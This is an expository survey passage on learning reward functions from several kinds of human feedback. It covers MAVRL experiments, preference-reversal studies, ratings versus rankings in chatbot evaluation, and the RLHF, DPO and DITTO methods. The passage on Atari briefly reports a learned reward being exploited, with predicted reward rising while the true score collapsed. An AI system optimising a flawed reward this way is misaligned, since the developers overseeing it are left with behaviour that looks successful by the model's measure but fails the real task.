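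Potential shaping may explain part of this, but not all of it. Baur and colleagues measured learned rewards with EPIC distance, which is zero for reward functions that differ only in shaping, scale or a constant. In one of their gridworlds, a reward learned from ratings was closer to the true reward than one learned from a demonstration (0.59 against 0.65), but the policy trained on it scored 41 out of 100, against 80 for the policy trained on the demonstration reward. EPIC distance is an average over all situations, so an error at the one step where the robot must turn may barely change it.

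Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, partly because each description in the simulation was the true average reward for a type of situation. Someone who could supply 10,000 such descriptions would have little need for reward learning. Metz and colleagues note that collecting them from people would be difficult.

They also added noise to the rewards behind the feedback. Moderate noise made the learned reward less accurate but sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections. They suggest that noise keeps the model from giving too much weight to small differences between nearly equal options. This is similar to the earlier result that noisy choices can reveal how strong a preference is.

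### Why averaging can fail

Metz and colleagues combined the channels by averaging the scores of the six trained reward models. In one running task, the combined score did as well as the best single channel. In another task, with a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average result for single channels, and sometimes worse. A second version, which gave less weight to models whose predictions were less certain, also failed in some cases. Preliminary tests suggested that a well-chosen subset of channels would do better than all six.

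Averaging the models can mislead because they use different units. A model trained on ratings might score one route three points above another, while a model trained on comparisons scores it one point below. The average favours the first route because the ratings model's numbers are larger, even if the comparisons were much better evidence.

Averaging also gives weight to models that have no relevant evidence. A model trained only on demonstrations still outputs a value for a corner of the house that no demonstration visited, and this by-product of training enters the average like any other value. A learner that multiplies likelihoods avoids this, because a demonstration that contains no information about the corner has about the same likelihood whatever the corner's value is.

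### One reward with four likelihoods

MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, works in this second way. It uses a separate likelihood for each of four kinds of feedback and fits one reward function to all of them. One neural network estimates the reward at each step, along with a variance that expresses its uncertainty. A second network estimates the long-run value of each action, which the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops require, and a penalty keeps the two networks consistent. Training adjusts both networks to make the feedback more probable while keeping the reward estimates from moving too far from a prior.

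Comparisons and demonstrations follow the Boltzmann rule, with demonstrations treated as a series of choices between actions. Stops become more likely as mistakes build up. Ratings have boundaries, or cut-points, between neighbouring scores:

P(rating k | r) = F(ψₖ − r(trajectory)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − r(trajectory))

Here ψₖ is the upper boundary of score k, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the boundaries for four stars are 1 and 2, a trajectory worth 1.5 gets four stars about 24% of the time and a higher or lower score the rest of the time. The learner estimates the boundaries along with the reward, so the step from two stars to three can differ in size from the step from four to five.

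In maps of the rewards that MAVRL inferred in a gridworld, each channel had its own pattern of errors.

| Channel | What it showed well | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The reward along the expert's path | Large areas off the path stayed uncertain |
| Comparisons | A broad view of the grid | Some squares on the way to the goal looked as good as a goal |
| Ratings | The location of the goal | Little detail about the rest of the grid |
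| Stops | Areas to avoid | Little guidance on where to go instead |

The combined learner recovered both the good and the bad areas. Baur and colleagues then trained policies on the inferred rewards in six environments. On their scale, random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The four environments below are three gridworlds and a simulated moon landing. The other two were so easy that most combinations scored over 90.

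| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Sparse-reward grid | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
| Trap grid | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Moon landing | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

Averaging separately trained models gave scores of 55, 94, 47 and 60 in the same four environments. Joint inference was far better in three of them and slightly better in the sparse-reward grid. This supports using all the feedback to update one shared belief about the reward, provided that each kind of feedback is modelled with its own likelihood. On the grids, MAVRL also did at least about as well as the standard sampling method for Bayesian reward learning, in roughly a thirtieth of the time.

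On the moon landing task, demonstrations alone scored 116, which means that the learned reward was easier to train on than the true one. Adding three more kinds of feedback lowered the score. More evidence should not lower the expected score of an exact Bayesian learner with correct likelihoods, so the drop probably comes from the approximations in MAVRL or from chance in training.

The learner with four channels also had more feedback in total than the learners with one, so Baur and colleagues repeated the test with a fixed total of 64 pieces of feedback in each gridworld and used a search procedure to divide them among the channels. All four channels together scored 62 on the cliff grid, 53 on the sparse-reward grid and 46 on the trap grid. Comparisons alone did better on the last two, with 70 and 75. Demonstrations paired with ratings scored 99 on the cliff grid and 88 on the sparse-reward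 grid. When feedback is limited, two complementary channels can therefore work better than all four.

The researchers also changed the environments after the learner had inferred a reward, then trained new policies on that same reward. When the robot's actions became more random, policies based on combined feedback generally lost less than policies based on one kind of feedback. When gravity and wind were stronger in the moon-landing task, demonstrations alone still did better than the combination.

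### What one bad demonstration can do

Baur and colleagues also corrupted one channel at a time without telling the learner. For comparisons, the learner assumed a β of 5 when the real value was 0.01, which made the answers nearly random. For demonstrations, it assumed a β of 10 when the real value was 0.1. They added extra noise to the ratings, and they made the simulated person press the stop button much less readily than the learner assumed.

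| Corrupted channel | Cliff grid | Sparse-reward grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Comparisons | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Demonstrations | 38 | 50 | 73 |
| All four | 43 | 50 | 54 |

With corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its performance. Learners that had only the corrupted feedback often did far worse. For example, the ratings-only learner's score fell from 59 to 30 on the sparse-reward grid. Corrupted demonstrations cut the combined learner's performance to 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse-reward grid, but only to 77% on the trap grid. Each figure is an average of ten runs, and some are very uncertain. The spread on the sparse-reward grid suggests that each run either solved the task or failed, so a score of 90 there probably means that one of the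 ten runs failed, and a score of 50 that five did.

Learners did worse with the bad demonstration than with no demonstration. In the main experiment, learners with any two of the other three channels scored between 72 and 92 on the cliff grid and between 71 and 85 on the sparse-reward grid. Learners with three reliable channels and one bad demonstration scored 38 on the cliff grid and 50 on the sparse-reward grid. Pooling evidence protected the learner only if the learner didn't give too much weight to the bad source.

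Baur and colleagues call demonstrations the structural weak point, but their design gives reasons to treat that conclusion with caution. The gridworld learners received 64 comparisons and 64 ratings but only one demonstration, so nothing could average out its errors. Random answers about 64 different pairs show no consistent preference, but a learner that mistakes one aimless walk for an expert's will infer that every square along it was worth visiting. The learner also applied the assumed β of 10 at each step of the walk, which repeats the exponential penalty that Ghosal and colleagues describe. The four corruptions also differed in strength, so the test can't rank the channels by how fragile they are.

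This failure looks fixable within the common formalism. The value assumed for the demonstrator's β was wrong by a factor of 100, and Ghosal and colleagues recovered β from 20 calibration answers with an error of about 0.05. A learner using the true value would have given the walk almost no weight. Baur and colleagues say their method removes the need to set each channel's weight by hand, but the assumed β and the other noise settings still determine how much each channel counts. They add that a learner could infer these settings too.

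### One true reward behind every answer

Metz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues used a program, not people, to generate every rating, comparison and demonstration from a single true reward function or from experts trained on it. Ghosal and colleagues did the same in their simulations, and in their study with seven people, they told the participants what to value. The shared-reward assumption was therefore true by design. These experiments can show how channels differ in noise and in which parts of the reward they cover, but not whether a real person's channels agree.

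The corruption test does not fill this gap either. When one channel failed, the other three still reflected the true reward, so the learner was right to follow them. When Alice asks for toast and eats cake, both channels may be working properly, and there may be no correct majority to follow.

Baur and colleagues say that MAVRL's uncertainty estimates flag scarce or contradictory feedback. The maps do show high uncertainty where feedback was scarce, but contradictions can be harder to see. Suppose two channels' evidence about the value of a step forms bell curves, one centred on 0 and the other on 10, each with a variance of 1. Multiplying them gives a bell curve centred on 5 with a variance of 0.5, so the learner becomes more certain than either channel alone would make it, about a value that neither supports. MAVRL's likelihoods have other shapes, so it may not behave exactly this way.

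## People rank, rate and price the same options differently

The simulated people in those experiments answered every question using a single reward function. Since the late 1960s, psychologists and economists have tested whether real people do too. Their best-known counterexample is preference reversal, in which someone chooses one option over another and then puts a higher price on the option they turned down.

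### A safe bet and a long shot

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

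| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safe bet.

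Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether noise could explain this by assuming that each student has one true preference per pair but makes mistakes at different rates when choosing and pricing. This is close to the reward-learning model with one reward function and a separate β for each channel. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, fitting the table requires p(1 − p) to be 0.295. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. On a four-point scale, they rated the strength of their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 when they went on to reverse it and at 3.06 when they didn't.

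The check assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. But a sensible price for the safe bet must be below $4, while a price for the long shot can be anything up to $16. Careless pricing can therefore inflate the long shot's price more, which could explain some of the lopsidedness.

Economists suspected that people were careless because nothing was at stake. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the finding and tested alternative explanations, including the lack of real money. Reversals were about as common with real stakes as without. In a small earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, 14 students played the bets for money, and 11 reversed at least once. The researchers then tried to talk these 11 out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave way only when the experimenter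 explained how someone could trade the bets back and forth with them and take their money on every round. Two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* describes a replication in Las Vegas in which casino patrons made the same reversals.

### How the question changes the weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above what the bets were worth, while those for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below.

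A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the possible losses had no such effect on prices. The size of the prizes was correlated with which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not with which one they chose (−0.03).

The price people put on a bet also depends on whether they are buying or selling it. When people in this experiment named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, their prices for long shots fell to 4 cents below what the bets were worth. Reversals became less common, but 46 of the 66 people still made more reversals of the usual kind than of the opposite kind.

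Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, which first appeared in 1988, turned this into a general account. If an option has two attributes, x and y, its value under a mode of answering m is roughly

V_m(option) = a_m × x + b_m × y

The ratio of a_m to b_m, the weights on the two attributes, depends on how people are asked to respond. In one problem, people chose between a road safety programme that would leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million and one that would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds chose the programme that saved more lives. Another group saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good, a task called matching. Hardly any of their answers implied a preference for the more expensive programme. People give more weight to the attribute they consider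 most important, here lives, when they choose than when matching requires them to trade one number against the other.

Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, members of the public first adjusted pairs of treatments until they considered them equally good (matching), and then chose between them. They chose the treatment with the better health outcome 92% of the time, and experts did so 84% of the time, although people who were indifferent would have chosen it about half the time. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people give the most important attribute more weight when rating options than when matching them, but less than when choosing between them. Replacing comparisons with ratings may therefore change the relative weights of the attributes as well as the amount of noise.

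Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that the original preference reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots. If so, the error is mostly in the prices, and a learner could correct for it. But Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) argued that different weights can't account for all the data, and that people combine the attributes by a different rule when they rate than when they price. If they are right, a designer would need a different formula for each type of response, not just different weights in a single formula.

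A learner that makes the shared-reward assumption and ignores these differences would get an arbitrary answer. It would conclude from the students' choices that they like the two kinds of bet about equally, but from their prices that they strongly prefer long shots. If it multiplied the likelihoods, the strength of the inferred preference would depend on how many choices and prices it had collected.

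### Constructed or discovered?

One reading of these results is that people construct a preference when asked for one, rather than retrieving it from a complete set of stored values. They use whatever the question makes easy to compare. A student in the real-money experiment said that his assessment of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something."

The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival reading, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have consistent preferences but make mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, and that with practice, feedback and a reason to care, the mistakes disappear and their choices come to reflect those preferences.

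A learner should let people practise and trust their later answers if people already have preferences before they are asked. But if the question helps to create those preferences, practice may only make people consistent with whatever they practised on.

There is good evidence that people discover stable preferences. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets in repeated auctions. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and the remaining mismatches no longer favoured one direction. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when payments gave people a reason to report their true valuations, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted as well as any model could. Mismatches can still be common in such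 data, but a learner could treat them as noise.

However, people in the auctions may have been adjusting their prices towards the market price rather than learning their own preferences. In Grether and Cox's auctions, the person who asked for the least sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price. That price is near the bottom of the range, so anyone who adjusts towards it will usually ask for less next time. Asking prices for long shots vary the most, so they can fall the furthest. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) removed this downward pull by using the middle price instead. In its experiment, 175 students traded a safe bet (an 81% chance of £4) and a long shot (a 19% chance of £18) over six rounds, then chose between them. The computer picked one decision at random and carried it out for real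 money.

| | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The selling prices became somewhat less lopsided, but the total number of reversals did not fall. People also initially asked for more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, but by round six this gap was no longer significant among the traders who set the market price. Some disagreements between channels may therefore be mistakes that people stop making with practice, though others persist.

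Loomes and colleagues also discuss experiments that used people's inconsistent choices to make them lose money in a cycle of trades. People quickly learned to avoid this and applied what they had learned to new bets. But hardly anyone meets such a cycle outside a confidence trick, so the experiments may show that people can learn to be consistent when inconsistency loses them money, while revealing little about which of their answers was right.

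Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found a pattern that fits poorly with the discovery hypothesis. A moderate amount of trading eliminated the usual reversal, but more trading produced the opposite one. People lowered their bids after bad outcomes, apparently by too much. A learner that stopped at the right moment would have found consistent preferences, but the timing would not have made those answers truer than earlier or later ones.

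The evidence favours the view that people construct their preferences for unfamiliar gambles when asked, with a real but limited role for learning. It is weaker for everyday values, where people may already have clear preferences, such as not wanting wheel marks on the rug.

### Same values or different values?

Economists face a practical version of this problem when they combine surveys with records of what people did. Surveys can describe options that don't exist yet, and the records come from real decisions. *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) gives a test for whether the two sources can share one set of values.

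Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and people choose by the Boltzmann rule, with weights w_s and rationality coefficient β_s for source s. From their choices we can estimate only the product β_s × w_s, which has one coefficient for each feature. If two sources share the same weights and differ only in noise, the coefficients from one must be a constant multiple of the coefficients from the other.

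In one example, an owner cares about both the rug and time. From clicks, the learner estimates −2 for crossing the rug and −1 for each minute of delay.

| Estimates from demonstrations | Minutes of delay as bad as one crossing | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for crossing, −0.5 per minute | 2, the same as for clicks | Same values, half the β |
| −0.5 for crossing, −1 per minute | 0.5 | Different trade-off |

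No choice of β can turn the second row into the clicks' estimates, because β multiplies both numbers equally.

Real estimates contain sampling error, so the ratios never match exactly. The analyst first fits each source separately and adds the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well the models fit. The analyst then fits both sources together, with one set of weights but a free ratio between the two βs. The test statistic is

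−2 × [L_joint − (L₁ + L₂)]

With K features, the separate models have 2K free parameters and the joint model has K + 1, so the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom if the weights are the same. For the rug and the delay, K is 2 and the 5% threshold is 3.84. If the log-likelihoods of the separate fits add up to −600 and that of the joint fit is −601, the statistic is 2 and one set of values is compatible with the data. If the joint fit's log-likelihood is −610, the statistic is 20 and the analyst rejects a single set of values. The analyst waits until the weights pass this test before asking whether the βs differ too. Leaving out the free ratio would make a source that is only noisier look like one with different values.

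*Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, 1994) applied this approach to water recreation in Alberta. It compared the sites people had visited with the choices they made between hypothetical sites. Models fitted separately to the two kinds of data looked different, but the underlying preferences were similar once the analysis allowed for different amounts of noise. Much of the apparent conflict between what people said and did was therefore a difference in β.

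Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets would very probably fail such a test if the analyst turned the prices into rankings. Possible losses affected choices but had no such effect on prices, while prizes affected prices but had no such effect on choices, so the difference between choices and prices is not a change of scale.

The test can't show why the weights differ. The person may have different values in the two settings, but a missing feature, a wrong choice set or a bias in one channel would also produce a rejection. Passing doesn't prove that the values are the same either, since the sample may be too small to detect a difference, and the test would miss a bias that affects both sources equally. Still, it tests the part of the shared-reward assumption that remains even when each channel has its own β. A developer could apply it to demonstrations and comparisons, or to what users say they want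 and what keeps them clicking.

### Scoring answers and picking winners

Chatbot developers collect both ratings and comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two agree. In one format, people scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted each pair of scores into a comparison, so an answer that scored 5 beat one that scored 4, and equal scores counted as a tie. They counted the formats as inconsistent whenever this result differed from the direct comparison.

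By this count, ratings and rankings disagreed on 59.4% of 500 human comparisons. They disagreed on 58% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

Most of these disagreements were mild. In 45% of the human comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that the two formats matched in 40.6% of comparisons, only modestly more than the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and winners.

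People also disagree when the format stays the same. In a separate check, Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the rankings in the same way gives 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different samples and one uses a majority verdict, but they suggest that changing the format caused little more disagreement than changing the person.

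The disagreements were also concentrated among pairs of answers that people considered close in quality. Noise would produce this pattern, because a small random change in judgment can turn a win into a tie or a loss when two answers are nearly equal. With the bets, however, people reversed preferences they had called fairly strong.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that people apply different standards when they rate answers than when they compare them. Their abstract describes people who rate denser answers higher but favour accuracy in direct comparisons. In one of their examples, however, the people who compared the answers preferred the denser one, and the people who rated it marked it down for density. If the difference can go either way, no fixed correction to the weights on qualities such as density and accuracy would remove it.

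The results after training are better evidence that the standards differ. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot, and people compared its choices with answers from an older OpenAI model.

| How people judged the answers | Gain in win rate, ratings-trained | Gain in win rate, rankings-trained |
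|---|---|---|
| By ranking | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to a randomly chosen answer from the same chatbot. If the formats differed only in noise, the better reward model should tend to lead under both. Instead, the rankings-trained model's large lead disappeared when people rated the answers, and the other model's 0.7-point lead is too small to mean much. A developer who trains and tests with the same format could therefore overestimate how much the chatbot has improved.

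A later paper, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), tested whether pairwise comparisons or absolute scores are easier to distort. Language models judged answers with added features that the judges liked but that didn't make the answers better. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of absolute scores. Side-by-side comparison apparently draws attention to whatever differs between two answers, including differences that shouldn't matter. Because the judges were AI models, the result doesn't show that people are misled in the same way.

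### Judging the outcome or the decision

People can also answer the same comparison question in different ways. Reward learning usually assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how well the robot acted given where it started. They measure this by regret, the amount of reward that the robot's behaviour in the clip gave up. In a world without chance,

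regret(clip) = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given situation.

Suppose delivering the mug adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. In the first clip, the robot starts one step from the sink, turns away, comes back and delivers the mug on its third step. In the second, it starts ten steps away and takes three steps straight towards the sink.

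| | Sum of rewards | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawdles, then delivers | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Heads straight for the sink | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With β = 1, someone who compares sums would almost certainly pick the first clip, while someone who compares regret would pick the second 88% of the time. If the owner keeps picking the second clip, a learner that assumes the owner compares sums may conclude that the owner doesn't much care about getting the mug to the sink.

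Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known rewards and asked them to compare short clips from it. The regret model predicted their choices better than the sum model did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to better policies.

They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, while comparisons based on sums do not in several settings. For example, if all clips have the same length, adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no comparison based on sums. But each step is now worth 4 instead of −1, so the robot gets more reward by wandering forever than by delivering the mug and finishing. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable theorem for noisy comparisons avoids this problem because it assumes people can compare clips of different lengths.

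The regret model requires more of both the learner and the person. The learner has to work out the best possible continuation under every candidate reward function, and the person has to know roughly what the robot could have done. An owner who doesn't know that the shortcut is locked will rate the robot lower for taking the long way.

Which model fits also depends on how the researcher asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's comparisons follow a chosen model without changing what they valued. They showed some people the sums or the regrets, trained others to use one of them, and reworded the question for a third group. All three approaches had a significant effect. So besides adjusting the likelihood, a designer can sometimes reduce misspecification by changing the question.

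## Demonstrations and comparisons in the training of language models

Most chatbots learn from demonstrations first and comparisons second. A language model starts out predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from the internet. At that stage it can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on answers that people wrote, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and after that on people's choices between answers the model produced.

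### One whole answer, or the gap between two

In supervised fine-tuning, a person writes a good answer y to a prompt x, and the developer adjusts the model π to make that answer more probable. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log π(y | x) = −Σ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a short answer, the whole answer has a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 3.9. Training raises that probability. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the combined probability of the other answers falls by the same amount, even if the writer would have liked some of them just as much.

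In the second stage, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y). Its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1. Scores of 3 and 2 give a loss of 0.31, and so do scores of 103 and 102, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. So when a judge picks the less bad of two wrong answers, the comparison doesn't record that both were wrong.

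The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ × E[log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))]

Here the chatbot produces the answers y, and π_SFT is the model from the first stage. The second term penalises the chatbot for giving answers that π_SFT would rarely give. High scores for such answers are more likely to be mistakes of the reward model.

Supervised fine-tuning also fits the common formalism. If we define the reward of an answer as log π(y | x), the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 recovers π(y | x). The writer in effect chooses from all possible texts, rather than from two as the judge does. This interpretation treats habits as values. For example, if writers produce an answer with a greeting nine times as often as the same answer without one, the implied reward for the greeting is ln 9, or about 2.2, even if nobody values greetings.

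### What each stage added

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations and comparisons in nine video games. Their program first copied an expert's play. It then trained using a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. In most runs, another program made the comparisons using the true game score.

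The program played better when it learned from both demonstrations and comparisons than from imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro it exceeded human performance, which perfect copying can't do. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Early in training, clips of the program's play are too similar for a choice between them to teach it much.

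Human judges did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in three. Ibarz and colleagues had told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the learned reward led the player to repeat pointless actions without progressing. The reward model also needed continued supervision. When the researchers stopped collecting comparisons and trained a new player on the finished reward model, the predicted reward in three games rose while the real score collapsed.

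OpenAI applied the same sequence to language in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to many of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first stage and ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the second. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, producing 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The same person had judged all the pairs in a ranking on the same occasion, so their errors weren't independent. Processing all the pairs from each ranking together prevented the overfitting.

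The contractors preferred the final model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time and to the largest model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time, so the second stage helped considerably. This doesn't show that a comparison is worth more than a demonstration, since the second stage had more prompts and the reinforcement learning run used about twelve times as much computing power as the fine-tuning run. The results do suggest that imitation is the wrong training objective, because the demonstration-only model became worse at predicting unseen written answers after one pass through the data, yet people's ratings of its own answers kept improving with further passes.

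Developers have since changed where the comparisons come from and what they are for. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert explains that developers now build some pairs automatically. For example, they ask a model to describe the ocean with and without an instruction to use only lowercase letters, and label the lowercase answer as better. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result, so developers use human preferences mainly where no single answer is correct, as with tone or the quality of a poem. Some developers also have a model judge answers by written principles. According to Lambert, nearly everyone who trains on preferences still reduces each one to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards how strong the preference was.

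### When the reward model should make no difference

A developer can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the chatbot's own probabilities where the reward would go:

loss = −log σ(λ × [log(π(better) / π_SFT(better)) − log(π(worse) / π_SFT(worse))])

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning usually works better than training the chatbot directly on comparisons. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack. The chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning don't add any either, because the reward model labels them.

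They prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same chatbot. In the simplest version, which leaves out π_SFT and rewards the chatbot for keeping its answers varied, the best policy for a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). Suppose the reward model can represent all and only functions of the form log π. If log π* fits the comparisons best, the first step returns log π* as the reward, and the second step returns exp(log π*), which is π*. Training directly on the comparisons also finds π*. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

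This theorem is about two ways of learning from the same comparisons. It doesn't show that written answers and comparisons carry the same information, and the previous sections give several reasons why they don't.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a second theorem, which does concern demonstrations. If a developer labels each written answer as better than one the model has just produced, and uses a loss that grows linearly with the gap between the two, the average update is exactly the same as in supervised fine-tuning. This is because lowering the probability of the model's own answers has no effect on average. For example, if the model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, training pushes against A four times as often as against B. But each push against B shifts the balance between them four times as far, in the opposite direction, so the pushes cancel.

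### Answers are easier to judge than to produce

In practice the two routes don't give equal results. Swamy and colleagues trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm for both routes. In the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO then trained the model on the best and worst. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data.

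They then tested possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra machine-labelled examples make training easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only comparisons between answers from one model | The reward model still improved a directly trained chatbot |
| Judging is simpler than producing | Ask for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge | The advantage shrank to about 1 point |
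| Judging is simpler than producing | Score summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary, so that a judge must know the reference | The advantage disappeared |

Their explanation is that a network needs fewer examples to learn a simple rule for judging answers than to learn how to produce them. In a maze, for example, a learner can judge a route just by knowing that it should reach the exit without going through walls, but to produce one it has to know which way to turn at every junction. Reinforcement learning can work out the turns from the rule. Direct training has to learn them from the comparisons, so it considers many policies that aren't the best for any simple reward. Reinforcement learning's advantage should vanish with unlimited data.

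The last two tests are the strongest evidence, because the hypothesis predicted results that rival hypotheses didn't. A reward model much smaller than the chatbot also picked good summaries about as well as one the chatbot's size, which further supports the hypothesis. But all the experiments tested small models on summarisation, and the two-word and word-overlap tasks are unusual in other ways.

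The result also concerns what is easy for a network to learn, not what is easy for people. Lambert makes the claim about people, arguing that they can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write one as good. Someone who can't write a sonnet may still know which of two sonnets they prefer. If so, comparisons can capture qualities that no available writer could demonstrate. But judging isn't always easier than writing. Checking a long legal summary can require reading the whole contract, which the summary's writer has already done.

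### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method that turns a handful of written examples into many comparisons. It is meant for one person who wants a chatbot to write as they do. DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the examples, using supervised learning. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO labels the person's text as better than each of them. After DITTO trains the model on these comparisons with DPO, the improved model writes new answers and the process repeats.

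About 70% of the pairs compare the person's text with the model's latest answers, and 20% compare it with answers from earlier rounds. The other 10% contain only the model's answers, with the later answer labelled as better on the assumption that the model improves each round.

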